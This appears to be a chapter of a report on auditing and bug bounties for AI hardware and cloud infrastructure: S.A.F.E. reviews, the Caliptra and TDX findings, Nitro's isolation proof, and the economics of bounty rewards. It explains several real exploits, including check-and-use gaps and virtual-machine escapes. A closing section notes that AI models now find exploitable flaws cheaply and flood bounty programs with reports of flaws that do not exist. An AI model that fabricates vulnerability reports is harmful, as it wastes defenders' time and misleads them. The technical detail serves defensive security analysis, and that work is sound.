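### How a S.A.F.E. review works

Cloud companies have long paid for audits of their suppliers' firmware, but each company usually kept the results to itself. Microsoft and Google therefore created S.A.F.E. (Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement) with the Open Compute Project, an organization where companies share data center hardware designs. Bryankel (2023) writes in *OCP-SAFE, a systematic hardware security appraisal framework* that the aim is for one review to serve every buyer.

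OCP Security Workgroup's *Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement* (2023) sets out the process:

1. The device's maker chooses a reviewer that the project has approved.
2. The reviewer checks the maker's threat model, or writes one if none exists. It lists what the device must protect, who might attack it, what they can do, and every point where they could start.
3. The two sides agree on a scope, and the reviewer examines the device's design and source code.
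4. The maker fixes the flaws, and the reviewer tests the fixes.
5. The reviewer writes a detailed report for the maker, which usually stays confidential, and signs a short one for publication.

A review can have one of three scopes, each including the one before. Scope 1 covers the code and architecture. Reviewers look for memory errors, ways around secure boot, passwords or keys written into the code, and debugging functions that the maker forgot to remove. Scope 2 adds the boundaries between parts that don't fully trust each other, such as a trusted execution environment and the system around it. Scope 3 adds physical attacks, including glitching, in which an attacker briefly disturbs a chip's power supply to make it skip an instruction. One processor can have a scope 3 review for its root of trust and a scope 2 review for its main cores.

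In *OCP S.A.F.E. How-to*, Kondziela, Dragusin and Anderson (2025) give examples from their work at the security firm NCC Group. In one device, the boundary between the main system and a new trusted execution environment was so unclear that either could be used to attack the other. In another, a short series of glitching tests showed that an attacker could plausibly bypass the firmware checks at startup.

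The short report from a S.A.F.E. review only confirms that an approved reviewer did the work and lists the flaws with severity scores. The framework has no list of required features and no pass or fail result, so buyers decide which flaws they can accept. A flaw that requires an hour alone with the machine might matter much more in a rented rack in someone else's building than in a guarded building.

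The short report also contains a hash of the exact firmware the reviewer examined, so it can add the evidence of safety that attestation lacks. In the earlier example with four-digit files, the genuine main firmware was 5678 and its hash was 52. If a short report covers hash 52, a remote checker has some reason to trust a chip that attests to it. If an update changes the file to 5700, the hash becomes 74, which the report doesn't cover, even if the update changes only one line. The framework therefore calls for a review of every production version, though the reviewer of an update can concentrate on what changed.

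A short report may list no flaws even if the reviewer found several dozen, because the maker can fix them all before publication. The maker can also leave out flaws that need more time to fix, typically for up to 90 days, or withhold the whole report. According to Kondziela and colleagues, nothing from a review becomes public unless the maker asks for it.

### What S.O.L.I.D. adds

The Open Compute Project published a list of requirements in January 2026 under the name S.O.L.I.D. (Securing Of Latest Infrastructure Devices). Hummel (2026), in *Requirements*, makes a S.A.F.E. review with a published short report one of them. Several others address attacks that researchers have already demonstrated:

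| Requirement | Related attack |
|---|---|
| Owners can configure shared accelerators and performance counters so that they don't leak data between customers | Reading a neighbor's activity through Nvidia's page counters |
| Owners can completely erase user data between uses | LeftoverLocals, which read data that another program left in a GPU |
| Every PCIe device sits behind an IOMMU that is turned on | Eclypsium's change to a model's weights through a network processor |
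| Nobody can change firmware after startup | Cloudborne, in which altered firmware survived into the next rental |
| Devices refuse old firmware versions | An insider installing a version with a known flaw |

A device can meet such requirements and still be vulnerable. S.O.L.I.D. calls for encrypted system memory, but the servers in the TEE.fail attack had it, and GPUBreach took over a host with its IOMMU enabled. The list ensures that a protection exists, and the reviewer who audits the device looks for ways around it.

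Semiconductor Engineering's *How OCP S.O.L.I.D. Completes The Data Center Security Picture* explains which categories of requirements apply to which products. Accelerators have to meet the general requirements and those for system memory and roots of trust. The networking category, which covers encrypted traffic, applies to network cards, switches and routers. No category seems to cover the direct links between accelerators, although these links carry model weights and users' data.

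The article recommends reviewing a chip while it is still a design, when a fix takes "just meeting time". It promotes a review service from the test-equipment company Keysight, which has an obvious interest in early reviews. The argument is still sound, because an owner can do little about a mistake already in silicon, as Caliptra's ROM flaw showed.

Hummel describes the S.O.L.I.D. requirements as practical guidance rather than exact specifications, and allows buyers to accept products with known flaws if they can limit the damage elsewhere. The requirements have force only if large buyers insist on them.

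### 26 flaws in Caliptra

Microsoft hired NCC Group to review Caliptra, the open root of trust, before companies built it into their chips. The review followed the S.A.F.E. rules, and the full report is public. *Caliptra Security Assessment* (Kisliakov, Puncer Kugler and colleagues, 2023) says that two consultants spent 30 person-days on the ROM code and firmware in August and September 2023.

They reported 26 issues. None was critical, two were high risk, five medium and six low. The other 13 were informational, such as confusing code that might cause a mistake later.

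One of the high-risk flaws allowed malicious code elsewhere on the chip to make Caliptra verify a clean firmware file and then load a harmful one. Caliptra shared a hashing unit with the rest of the chip, and a lock was supposed to let only one side use it at a time. The ROM code's check of the lock left a gap, and Caliptra could read the unit's result even while the other side held the lock.

The other high-risk flaw could break attestation. Caliptra derives keys for other parts of the chip from measurements, which it arranges in a tree. Suppose C1 and C2 are both children of C0. The measurement for C1 includes C0, plus internal information about the chip if either C0 or C1 has a certain flag turned on. When a program created C2 with the flag on, the code also turned it on in C0. This changed the measurement for C1, and therefore its key, although C1 itself had not changed. An attacker who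 created C2 at the right moment could make Caliptra certify one key for C1 and sign with another.

The medium-risk issues included a timing leak that exposed secret identifiers and a command that could corrupt the tree. Several of the low-risk issues could only stop Caliptra from working. The consultants found only one memory-corruption error, which had little impact, and credited the programming language Rust, which prevents most such errors. But Rust lets programmers turn off its checks in blocks marked "unsafe". Caliptra had hundreds of these blocks, too many to examine in 30 days, so the consultants concentrated on those an attacker could reach.

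NCC Group tested the fixes in October and found another medium-risk issue: some of Caliptra's defenses against glitching were themselves easy to glitch. According to the summary, the Caliptra team correctly fixed every finding, but the table of findings lists one informational issue as a risk the team had accepted.

The review clearly improved Caliptra, but it couldn't prevent flaws in later versions. CVE-2026-11835, the flaw that let a chip run firmware it hadn't measured, was in version 2.1 of the ROM, released two years after the review. The consultants had already found one mistake of this kind. They had also praised Caliptra's command mailbox, whose hardware copies each message to private memory before it is checked. In the 2026 flaw, the firmware was held in memory outside Caliptra's core, where that protection apparently didn't apply.

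### 100 days on Private AI Compute

NCC Group also reviewed Google's Private AI Compute. Its public report for Google divides the work of ten consultants between April and September 2025, and the writing of the report, into four blocks:

| Work | Person-days |
|---|---|
| Architecture of the whole system | 21 |
| Encryption and attestation between the phone, the frontend and the servers behind it | 20 |
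| Frontend code, the relay that hides users' network addresses, the public log of programs, and limits on outgoing data | 44 |
| Writing and checking the public report | 15 |

The hardened TPU platform appears only in the architecture review, as one of six parts of the system. If the consultants divided their time evenly, they spent three and a half days on the platform. An architecture review examines how a system should work, so it wouldn't normally find a mistake in a TPU's firmware or circuits. Google also excluded the AMD-based platform that protects the frontend and other services from its administrators.

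NCC Group reported 11 issues: three medium-risk, four low-risk and four informational. Two of the medium-risk issues could let an attacker exhaust a server's memory by sending too many messages or an enormous attestation message before the encrypted connection was ready. Google said it was working on both.

The remaining medium-risk issue was the timing leak in the relay. A phone first contacts a server that knows its identity and then sends its prompt anonymously through a relay run by Cloudflare or Fastly. An insider who compared the times of the two connections might link the prompt to the phone, especially if few people were using the service or someone regularly uploaded unusually large documents. Google called the risk theoretical because so many people use the service at once. NCC Group agreed that this makes the attack difficult, but considered timing the most prominent privacy risk,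 partly because a single insider might carry it out undetected.

The auditors also had to take much on trust. They had no access to the system, so Google shared a screen and deliberately crashed three programs to show that crashing programs don't save users' data. The auditors couldn't confirm Google's statement that only those three programs handle raw user data. They looked quickly through more than 370 connections to other Google services, sometimes guessing which description belonged to which service.

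The tool for checking Google's public log of programs had a flaw that let someone who controlled its input make it show a fake program as valid. Google said it had fixed the flaw. At the time, an auditor still needed access to Google's internal systems to complete the check.

NCC Group concluded that the design protects users well against malicious insiders unless Google as a whole decides to expose their data. The evidence for this is stronger for the network and server software than for the TPU. The auditors accepted that users have to trust Google as the chip's designer, for the same reasons they have to trust any maker of AI hardware.

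### Two reviews of Intel's TDX

Google has also examined a supplier's product, Intel's TDX technology for confidential virtual machines. Google rents out machines that use TDX, so a flaw in it would affect Google's customers.

Google's security engineers worked with Intel for nine months on a review of Intel's TDX, published in April 2023. Intel gave them source code and internal documents. They considered 81 possible attacks and confirmed ten security flaws, which Intel fixed before it sold processors with TDX widely. Nine months is a long time for an audit, and few buyers are important enough to a chipmaker to get that kind of access.

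In February 2026, the two companies published a review of TDX 1.5, which added live migration. This feature moves a running virtual machine to another server without stopping it, so the cloud company can repair the first server. The host carries the machine's encrypted memory and settings across but shouldn't be able to read or change them.

The review found five vulnerabilities, and the most serious, CVE-2025-30513, was in live migration. A virtual machine's settings include a debugging option that lets the host read the machine's memory, so it must stay off for any machine with secrets. During a migration, a malicious host could turn debugging on after TDX had checked the settings, and could then read the migrated machine's memory.

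The customer's attestation wouldn't have helped, because the host could begin the migration after the virtual machine had started normally, proved that it was protected, and received the keys to a model's weights. Intel fixed the flaw with an update, which the cloud companies had to install.

In both TDX and Caliptra, reviewers examined an early version closely, and a serious flaw later turned up in code for a newer feature. A review from 2023 is therefore weak evidence about a product that has since gained features. It also doesn't show how many flaws remain in the old code. If two teams review the same code independently, the overlap between their findings gives a rough estimate of that number. Suppose each team finds 20 flaws, and 10 are the same. Each has found half of the other's flaws, which suggests that each found about half of all the flaws and that the total is about 40. Together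 they know of 30, so about 10 remain. This estimate is probably too low, since both teams tend to find the easy flaws. Published audits rarely include the figures needed to calculate it.

### Which firmware did the auditors read?

AMD's MI300X AI accelerator was an early S.A.F.E. test case. Bryankel reports that AMD was one of the first companies to try publishing a short audit report, but describes none of the findings.

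Supermicro's *AMD Security Bulletin AMD-SB-6016, February 2025* (2025) warned of three flaws, one rated high severity, in the chip's satellite management controller, a small computer used to administer the accelerator remotely. The flaws could corrupt data or stop the controller from working. In one case, someone with the necessary privileges could crash the controller's software by putting special characters in a command.

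It is unclear whether the auditors missed these flaws. An accelerator contains several pieces of firmware, and the review may not have covered this one. Even if it did, the flaws might have entered the code after the review.

The experience of the firmware company AMI seems to be stronger evidence against audits. AMI (2025) announced that it was the only independent firmware company with S.A.F.E. approval, after reviews of two products. One was MegaRAC Community Edition, firmware for management controllers, and the short report on that review is dated December 10, 2024. Three months later, CVE-2024-54085 became public. This vulnerability let an attacker on the network take over a MegaRAC controller without a password.

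However, the two events concern different products. AMI's *Redfish Authentication Bypass* (2025), the official record of the flaw, lists only MegaRAC SPx versions 12 and 13 as affected. AMI (2025) describes the Community Edition as an OpenBMC product, which means it is built on the open-source firmware of that name. The audited code was therefore probably unaffected, and the flaw is not evidence that the auditors did poor work.

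The case does show how a buyer could be misled. The editions share a brand name, and AMI announced the reviews in words that imply a pass mark, which S.A.F.E. doesn't have. In February 2025, two weeks before the flaw became public, AMI called its open-source products S.A.F.E. "certified". In October, AMI's *MegaRAC OneTree Community Edition 2.1 Achieves OCP S.A.F.E. Compliance* (2025) reported "compliance" for a later edition. A data center manager who remembered only that AMI had a certificate for MegaRAC might have felt safe with a vulnerable server.

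Even the right edition may not be enough. Eclypsium's *OpenBMC Security in Practice* notes that IBM, Intel, Supermicro and others maintain their own versions of OpenBMC, which makes it hard to know which flaws affect which servers. The hash in the short report removes this ambiguity only if buyers compare it with the hash of the firmware on their machines.

### What Amazon has proved about Nitro

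Amazon hired NCC Group in late 2022 to review the design of its Nitro System. *Public Report* (Redford, 2023) describes the work as an architecture review focused on specific claims Amazon had made about Nitro's security. Amazon has gone further than an audit for one part of the system, the Nitro Isolation Engine. It introduced the engine with its Graviton5 processor in December 2025, along with a mathematical proof that the engine keeps virtual machines apart.

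The engine is a small program that controls which memory each virtual machine can reach. The rest of the hypervisor is much larger and can change that access only through the engine. The engine's small size matters because proving things about software takes far more work than writing it. Amazon's engineers wrote the engine in Rust and used Isabelle, a program that checks every step of a proof.

Testing can't establish isolation, because there are too many cases to try. A single operation on two 64-bit numbers has 2^128 possible inputs, and a computer trying a billion per second would need about 10^22 years to test them all. A proof can cover every input by showing that isolation holds for an arbitrary one.

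Engineers usually state isolation as a rule about what a virtual machine can notice. Let s and t be two possible states of the whole server, and write s ~ t if they look the same to virtual machine B. The rule for an operation is:

if s ~ t, then step(s) ~ step(t)

If B can't tell two states apart before the operation, B can't tell them apart afterwards. If this holds for every operation, it also holds for any sequence of operations, since each one starts from two states that still look the same to B.

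For example, suppose virtual machine A has a page of memory containing a secret number, which is 7 in state s and 9 in state t. Everything else is identical, so the two states look the same to B. The engine then takes the page from A and gives it to B. If the engine doesn't erase the page first, B reads 7 in one case and 9 in the other, and the rule fails. If it erases the page, B reads 0 in both. LeftoverLocals came from an omission of this kind, and an attempt to prove the rule for those GPUs would have failed at that step.

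A proof only applies to what its model includes. The model in this example contains the pages and their owners but no clock. If erasing a page took longer when it contained certain values, B might learn something from the delay, and the proof would still be correct. Proofs of isolation commonly leave out timing, so they don't rule out side channels.

The proof also assumes that the processor behaves as its specification describes. A Rowhammer bit flip, a flaw in the processor or a hidden function added at the factory would break that assumption. The program Amazon runs has to match the one it proved correct, which depends on the compiler and secure boot. The proof covers only the engine, not the firmware in Nitro's other chips, the network services or the systems through which Amazon's staff manage servers.

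For AI services, the most important gap is the accelerator. The engine relies on the IOMMU to enforce its limits on which host memory a device can reach, and it doesn't control what a Trainium chip does with the weights and prompts in its own memory. It is unclear whether the host processors in Amazon's Trainium servers run the engine at all. One of the most dangerous kinds of flaw lets one customer read another's host memory. Where the engine does run, it makes such a flaw much less likely than any audit could.

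### Who pays and who may publish

Companies usually pay for the audits of their own products. Microsoft, a founder of Caliptra, paid NCC Group to review it, and Google and Amazon hired the same firm to review their products. A reviewer who wants more work has a reason to please the client. The S.A.F.E. rules are meant to limit this influence. The company under review can't control the reviewer, and the reviewer can't be affiliated with a business that sells vulnerabilities. A committee judges reviewers largely by their sample reports and can withdraw its approval. These rules don't prevent a firm from depending on a few large customers.

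The published reports show little sign that payment softened the findings. Kisliakov and colleagues described a way to run unsigned code on a chip whose main purpose is to prevent that. In the Private AI Compute report, NCC Group wrote that Google could expose users' data if it chose to, and that Google and a relay company could together identify users, perhaps under a court order. It also wrote that it knew of no commercially reasonable protection that Google had failed to use, a generous judgment given how briefly it examined the TPU.

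Who controls an audit's scope probably matters more than who pays for it. Auditors can report honestly on the parts they examine even if the owner has left out the hardest one. Some limits are reasonable, since Google can't open up AMD's processors, and a proper review of a TPU's circuits would take far longer than 100 days. But a user who reads that independent experts have examined Private AI Compute may assume that they examined the chip.

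The public sees only the audits that companies agree to release, and a company has little reason to release an unfavorable one. The reports described here may therefore make audited products in general seem more secure than they are. Google's reviews of Intel's TDX are less affected, because Google was a large customer with its own reasons to find flaws, though it still needed Intel's cooperation.

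Under S.A.F.E., a large buyer can request a review of a supplier's chip. Google, Amazon and Microsoft are the main buyers of the accelerators they design, so they have no outside customer in quite that position. Companies that rent TPU or Trainium chips in very large numbers, such as Anthropic, might have enough influence to ask for a review.

Google has promised further outside audits of Private AI Compute. It has also promised to include the service in its bug bounty program, which would bring in researchers Google hasn't chosen.

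## Bug bounties

A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders who find and report security flaws. The company publishes what researchers may test and roughly how much it pays for each kind of flaw. In an audit, the company pays chosen specialists for their time, whether or not they find anything. NCC Group was paid this way for its 100 days on Private AI Compute. A bounty pays only for results and is open to almost anyone, which brings in many more people. But the company can't tell them where to look, so a part of the system with no reported flaws may be one that nobody examined.

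### From a report to a payment

A researcher who finds a flaw in a Google product sends Google a description, an attack scenario and steps for reproducing it. According to Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025) in *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*, a security engineer then decides whether the flaw is real and how serious it is, and reports it to the product's team. A panel votes on the reward, usually within two to three weeks. Most reports never reach the panel, because the product is working as intended, the effect is too small, or someone else reported the flaw first. In 2023, Google paid 632 researchers from 68 countries.

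The quality of the report also affects the payment. Under Google's *Cloud Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, a poor report earns half the usual amount, and one that explains the cause and proposes a fix earns 1.5 times the usual amount, which could raise the top reward from $101,010 to $151,515.

Researchers usually have to keep a flaw secret until the company has fixed it. AWS asks them to report a problem within 72 hours of recognizing it. In return, it promises a reply within 24 hours, monthly updates and no legal action against research that follows its rules. NVIDIA forbids researchers from publishing anything about a flaw without its written permission. As with audits, the company has a lot of control over what the public learns, and many cloud flaws never receive a CVE.

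### What the companies pay for

| Program | Top reward | What it covers | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud | $101,010 before any quality bonus | In principle, any cloud product that handles fairly sensitive user data | Researchers may attack only their own accounts |
| Google's kvmCTF | $250,000 | KVM, the Linux hypervisor | Attacks take place in Google's test lab |
| AWS | No cash | AWS cloud services | Own accounts only; no physical attacks |
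| Nvidia's paid program | $15,000 | Container Toolkit and CUDA Toolkit | No physical attacks |
| Nvidia's unpaid program | No cash | All Nvidia products, including GPUs | No physical attacks |
| AMD | $30,000 | AMD products | No attacks that intercept network traffic |

Google's cloud bug bounty rules, as they stood in March 2025, and AWS's policy of July 2025 don't mention accelerators or firmware. Google's rules probably cover its TPUs, and AWS's policy probably covers its Trainium chips, since customers rent these as cloud services. A flaw that let one TPU customer reach another's data would probably count as a breach between customers, for which Google pays up to $25,000 if the attacker can only read the data and $50,000 if they can change it.

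It is unclear whether Google has kept its 2025 promise to add Private AI Compute to its bounty program. Google also has a separate program for AI products, with a top reward of $30,000. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* lists Search, the Gemini apps and Workspace among the products covered. That program deals with problems such as hidden instructions that cause a model to leak data, rather than flaws in the hardware the model runs on.

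Amazon's public bounty program excludes AWS. People who report flaws to AWS can receive store credit or merchandise. They can also be nominated for an invitation-only bounty program, according to The Stack's *AWS launches vulnerability disclosure program*. A researcher deciding whether to spend months on Trainium can't know in advance whether that program pays well.

Nvidia pays for reports of flaws in only a small part of its software. Its paid program offers up to $15,000 for the newest part of the Container Toolkit but no more than $5,000 for the interface to the CUDA driver. Reports about GPU hardware and firmware go to the unpaid program. According to the rules for the toolkit, it isn't meant to hide a GPU's activity from containers with access to that GPU, so Nvidia wouldn't pay for reports of many side channels.

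Hacking contests sometimes pay more. Pwn2Own Berlin 2026, which had a separate category for Nvidia products, awarded $1,298,250 across all categories for 47 previously unknown flaws (Childs, 2026, *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026*). The average of about $27,600 per flaw is well above Nvidia's own maximum bounty.

Apple has offered one of the largest bounties for a cloud AI service. In October 2024, it opened Private Cloud Compute, which runs on Apple's own chips, to researchers and offered up to $1 million for a remote attack that ran code with full privileges. It also released a virtual version of the server software that researchers can run on a Mac. Microsoft has offered up to $250,000 for flaws in its Hyper-V hypervisor, and Intel up to $100,000 for flaws in its hardware. It is unclear whether Microsoft would pay for a flaw in its Maia AI chip.

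### AMD's refusal to pay

A bug bounty program's rules can exclude a flaw that the company later fixes. A researcher in New Zealand, who gives his name as Paul, found that attackers could use AMD's automatic updater to run their own software on a victim's computer. The attacker had to intercept the computer's network traffic and replace the file the updater was downloading. BGR's *AMD Refuses To Pay A $10,000 Bug Bounty* reports that a flaw of this type would normally have earned $10,000. AMD's rules exclude attacks that depend on intercepting traffic, so it closed the report without paying. It also asked Paul to take down his blog post about the flaw, and then took 124 days to fix it.

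AMD followed its published rules, and companies need some limits to avoid paying for unrealistic attacks. But an updater downloads programs and runs them, so it should withstand an attacker on the network. AMD accepted that the flaw was real by fixing it and issuing a CVE. Without a bounty, the next person to find a similar flaw has little reason to tell AMD first.

### Two escapes to the host

In 2026, two researchers received very different rewards for escaping from a virtual machine to its host.

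Hyunwoo Kim found the first flaw, Januscape (CVE-2026-53359), in the KVM hypervisor. KVM keeps records of each virtual machine's memory in special pages. When it reused one of these pages, it checked the page's address but not its type, so it could pick the wrong page and corrupt its own records. The mistake had been in Linux for 16 years. According to Linux Pro Magazine's *New Linux Flaw Lets Attackers Escape VMs*, Januscape was the first such escape to work on both AMD and Intel processors, and an attacker could also use it to crash the host and every virtual machine on it.

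Kim used the flaw to attack a host that Google provides to researchers through its kvmCTF program. To win, researchers must capture a "flag", a piece of data that proves the attack worked. Google (2024) set the rewards at $250,000 for a full escape, $100,000 for writing to any host memory address, $50,000 for reading any address and $20,000 for a crash. Google paid Kim the full $250,000, according to Ars Technica's *Google pays $250K for Linux vulnerability allowing guest VM escapes* (2026). Linux developers released the fix shortly before the flaw became public in July. UW–Madison's *Cybersecurity Announcement* reported no known use of the flaw in real attacks, although a public demonstration existed.

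The second case began with a contest at Vercel, a cloud company whose Sandbox service runs code written by AI agents. Each sandbox is a small virtual machine on a server that Vercel rents from Amazon. For two weeks in August, Vercel (2026) offered up to $50,000 per report, from a total of $1 million, to anyone who could break out of a sandbox. Paulos Yibelo of the security firm pwn.ai received the maximum for reaching the host, from which an attacker could have read and changed other customers' data.

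iTnews' *Researchers turn PwnEscape Linux flaw into Firecracker breakout* reported that the PwnEscape flaw (CVE-2026-99999) was in the host's networking code. Vercel's chief executive had earlier announced it as a previously unknown hole in KVM. The flaw involves the checksum, a number used to check whether a packet of data has arrived undamaged. A virtual machine can leave the checksum for the host to calculate and tell the host where in the packet to write it.

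Yibelo chose to have the checksum written inside the packet's header, which Linux had already checked. The checksum overwrote the header's stated length, changing it from 20 bytes to 60. The whole packet was 28 bytes long, so when Linux copied 60 bytes, it included 32 bytes of the host's memory and sent them back to the attacker. Nvidia's Container Toolkit and the Caliptra ROM had similar gaps between check and use.

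Yibelo's team later published a demonstration that used the flaw to run code on the host with administrator privileges. The demonstration ran Firecracker, Amazon's open-source software for small virtual machines, without the restrictions that companies are supposed to use, so a similar attack on a well-configured server would be harder. AWS said its EC2, Lambda and Fargate services weren't affected. Companies that run their own KVM hosts had to install a new kernel and restart.

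### The dispute over price

Many security experts thought $50,000 was too little. Cybernews' *Massive zero-day* quotes an engineer who claimed the flaw would sell for $1 million on the underground market. It also contrasts Yibelo's reward with the $250,000 for Januscape. Malte Ubl, Vercel's chief technology officer, agreed that the system was inadequate and suggested a shared fund for flaws that affect every cloud company and AI lab.

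Three facts weaken the criticism implied by the comparison with Januscape. Google's rules require a flaw in KVM itself, so PwnEscape might not have qualified for that reward. Vercel had announced its limit before the contest began, and the $1 million figure is one person's estimate. Wang and colleagues note that companies that buy and resell attacks often offer far more than bounty programs, but only for a narrow range of flaws.

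Ubl's proposal addresses a more serious problem, which arises when one flaw affects many companies. Suppose fixing a flaw is worth $50,000 to each of 20 cloud companies. Together they should be willing to pay up to $1 million, but each benefits from the fix no matter who pays, so each has a reason to wait for another to offer the reward. A shared fund could pay a price closer to the flaw's full value if the companies could agree on how to divide the cost.

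### What Google got for higher rewards

In July 2024, Google raised the top reward in its main bounty program from $31,337 to $101,010, the first substantial change since 2013. Wang and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, used the company's records to study the effect. They compared the 18 months before the increase with the six months after. Their data covered 957 distinct flaws reported by 487 researchers. They used two Google programs with unchanged rewards as a comparison.

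They measured the response as an elasticity, the percentage change in the number of flaws divided by the percentage change in the average payment:

η = %ΔY / %ΔR

An elasticity of 1 means that doubling the payment doubles the number of flaws.

| Kind of flaw | Per month before | Per month after | Change in number | Change in average payment | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 35.4 | 48.3 | +37% | +177% | 0.21 |
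| High or critical severity | 9.9 | 15.3 | +55% | +230% | 0.24 |
| Reports of exceptional quality | 1.5 | 4.7 | +211% | +157% | 1.34 |

The largest response was in Tier 0, the products where a flaw could have a global impact. Researchers had been finding about one such flaw every three months, and after the increase they found more than three a month. The estimated elasticity was 7.24, but with so few flaws the true value could plausibly lie between about 2 and 32.

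The researchers also found that in July 2024 the number of Tier 0 flaws jumped by about 2.3 a month beyond what the earlier trend would predict. For all flaws together, the jump was small enough to be chance. The evidence that money brought in better reports is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it brought in more of them.

The number of newcomers each month hardly changed, but a few of them were unusually productive. Experienced researchers also found more of the most valuable flaws. This suggests that higher rewards mainly influence professionals, who can choose between programs, while people who find a flaw by accident will report it for a modest sum.

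Google's launch of a separate cloud program in October 2024 may also have contributed. Cote and Tulasiram (2024) wrote in *Introducing Google Cloud’s new Vulnerability Reward Program* that over 150 products now fell into the program's top two reward tiers. When Wang and colleagues left out all cloud flaws, the number of the most valuable kinds still rose, but the total didn't. Tier 0 reports also seemed to taper off in late 2025, perhaps because researchers had already found the easier flaws.

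### When a search pays for itself

A hunter has to pay for the search whether or not it succeeds. If the search costs C, the reward is R and the chance of earning it is p, the hunter breaks even when pR = C, so the chance needed is:

p = C / R

A bug hunter whose search costs $30,000, mostly in working time, needs a 60 percent chance of winning a $50,000 reward to break even, but only a 12 percent chance if the reward is $250,000. That chance depends on finding a flaw, reporting it first and convincing the company that it is in scope.

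Hardware adds a cost, H, so the chance needed becomes (C + H) / R. The table assumes H is $20,000, which could go toward buying GPUs or renting accelerators.

| Reward | Chance needed without hardware costs | Chance needed with $20,000 for hardware |
|---|---|---|
| $15,000 (Nvidia's maximum) | 200% | 333% |
| $50,000 (Vercel's maximum) | 60% | 100% |
| $101,010 (Google Cloud's maximum) | 30% | 50% |
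| $250,000 (Google's kvmCTF) | 12% | 20% |

A figure above 100 percent means the hunter loses money even if success is certain. Nvidia's rewards can pay for a quick search but not a long one. Much of the research on its GPUs comes from universities and security companies, which also gain publications or customers from their work.

Researchers can't buy the same access to custom accelerators as they can to Nvidia cards. Someone who owns an Nvidia card can attach measuring equipment to it, read its firmware and risk breaking it. Someone who rents a TPU or Trainium chip can run programs on it but can't do any of those things, and the bounty rules exclude physical attacks anyway. Software attacks are awkward too, because a successful escape could put the researcher on a host with other customers' data, which the rules forbid them to access. Outsiders can't test chips that aren't for rent, which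 included Maia in May 2026.

The owners could solve much of this by providing test machines. Google already does this for KVM, and Apple's virtual servers serve a similar purpose. A lab with a few TPU or Trainium servers and no real customers would reduce H to almost nothing, and might attract more research than a higher reward would.

### Hunting with AI

AI has made it much cheaper to search software for flaws. Yibelo's team used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the reasoning behind PwnEscape and spent less than $700 on access to the model. A 1.4 percent chance of winning $50,000 would be enough to cover that expense on average, but the $700 excludes the researchers' time and the tools they had built around the model.

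The security firm Searchlight Cyber used a version of the same model to find a way to take over websites that run WordPress. The work cost about $25, according to Techzine's *GPT-5.6 Sol discovered a wp2shell exploit in ten hours*. The firm's own account, *Exploit brokers pay $500,000 for a WordPress RCE* (2026), contrasts that cost with the price brokers offer for such an attack.

Other evidence suggests these cases aren't just luck. SEC-bench's *OpenAI Codex (v0.115.0) + GPT-5.4 (xhigh)* reports a test of an older model on 103 flaws with bounties totaling about $1.54 million. The model produced working demonstrations for flaws worth a total of $486,000. For several flaws with $55,000 bounties, the demonstration cost less than $20. Some hunters now want to automate the whole job. *we built a hackbot* (2026) describes two hunters' plan for a system that would work through a list of bounty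 targets, check its own findings and write the reports.

Easier searches also mean that more people compete to find the same flaws. A security engineer at Perplexity said his team had rediscovered PwnEscape in under two hours, according to Cybernews' *Critical Linux kernel vulnerability leads to full KVM escape*. The team started from a screenshot of Vercel's bounty notice and gave their AI assistant only a one-word hint. Linus Torvalds, who leads the development of Linux, now considers any flaw that AI finds to be public by definition, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security*.

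Suppose AI cuts the cost of a search to $3,000. A hunter seeking a $50,000 reward then needs a 6 percent chance of being paid to break even. A hunter with a 50 percent chance of finding the flaw would far exceed that if no one else were searching. But if nine equally fast rivals are certain to find the same flaw, a hunter who finds it will be first only about one time in ten, so the chance of being paid falls to about 5 percent, slightly below break-even.

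Companies also receive many AI-written reports of flaws that don't exist. Wang and colleagues write that in 2025 these greatly increased reviewers' workload, sometimes to a critical degree. GitHub responded by requiring a working demonstration. Vercel didn't pay for flaws found only by analyzing code, and Nvidia rejects theoretical findings and unproved warnings from code-checking tools. These rules filter out invented flaws, but they also make it harder to report real flaws that are difficult to demonstrate, as firmware flaws often are.

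Google has also changed its rewards. In May 2026, it raised its top Android reward from $1 million to $1.5 million, for a lasting attack that requires no action by the user on Pixel phones with its Titan M2 security chip. It also cut some rewards for its Chrome browser because AI had made finding certain flaws "almost routine", according to Android Authority's *Google will pay you $1.5M if you can hack Pixel's Titan M2* (2026). Google still expected to pay out more in total than the year before. Programs with less money may not be able to increase their spending. The bounty hunter theluckystrike reports in *Security Research Ops* that the Internet Bug Bounty, which pays for reports of flaws in widely used open-source software, cut its top payment from $9,250 to $2,257 and then paused because AI-assisted reports were arriving faster than developers could fix the flaws.

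So far, the vulnerabilities that AI has found most cheaply have been in code that anyone can download, such as Linux and WordPress. The firmware for TPU, Trainium and Maia chips is mostly closed, so outsiders can't search it the same way. The companies that wrote it can, and they have little excuse not to when a search costs a few hundred dollars.

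## Whether custom chips are safer than bought ones

Google, Amazon and Microsoft can search the firmware of their own accelerators, which outsiders can't read, and can change the chip, the driver and the server to suit each other. That is a reason to expect these accelerators to be safer than the ones they buy. But hardly anyone else examines the custom chips, so a serious mistake could go unnoticed for longer.

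### The case for custom chips

Custom chips have fewer functions than GPUs and so need less code, which usually means fewer mistakes and fewer operations that an attacker can misuse.

Google's Pixel phones offer a rough test, because they contain both a small TPU and a graphics chip. Google's *Pixel Update Bulletin* (2025) for December listed seven flaws in the TPU, six of them high severity, and none in the graphics chip. Google's *Pixel Update Bulletin* (2026) for June listed three more in the TPU and its driver, one of them critical, and two in the graphics chip. These counts may leave out graphics flaws that Google published in its general Android bulletins. Still, they show that a chip built for a narrow purpose can have serious flaws in its code.

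The security firm CertiK found two of the June flaws. One was in the firmware that handles the command to run a model, according to Intruder, a vulnerability-tracking service. A number could grow too large for its format, causing the firmware to write past the end of a buffer. To exploit this flaw, an attacker first needed administrator access to the phone. CertiK's *AI Security Must Go Beyond the Model* says the two flaws might let an attacker run unauthorized operations on the chip or read its data. Like the phone's chip, a cloud TPU has to accept commands from a less trusted program, even if it has few other functions.

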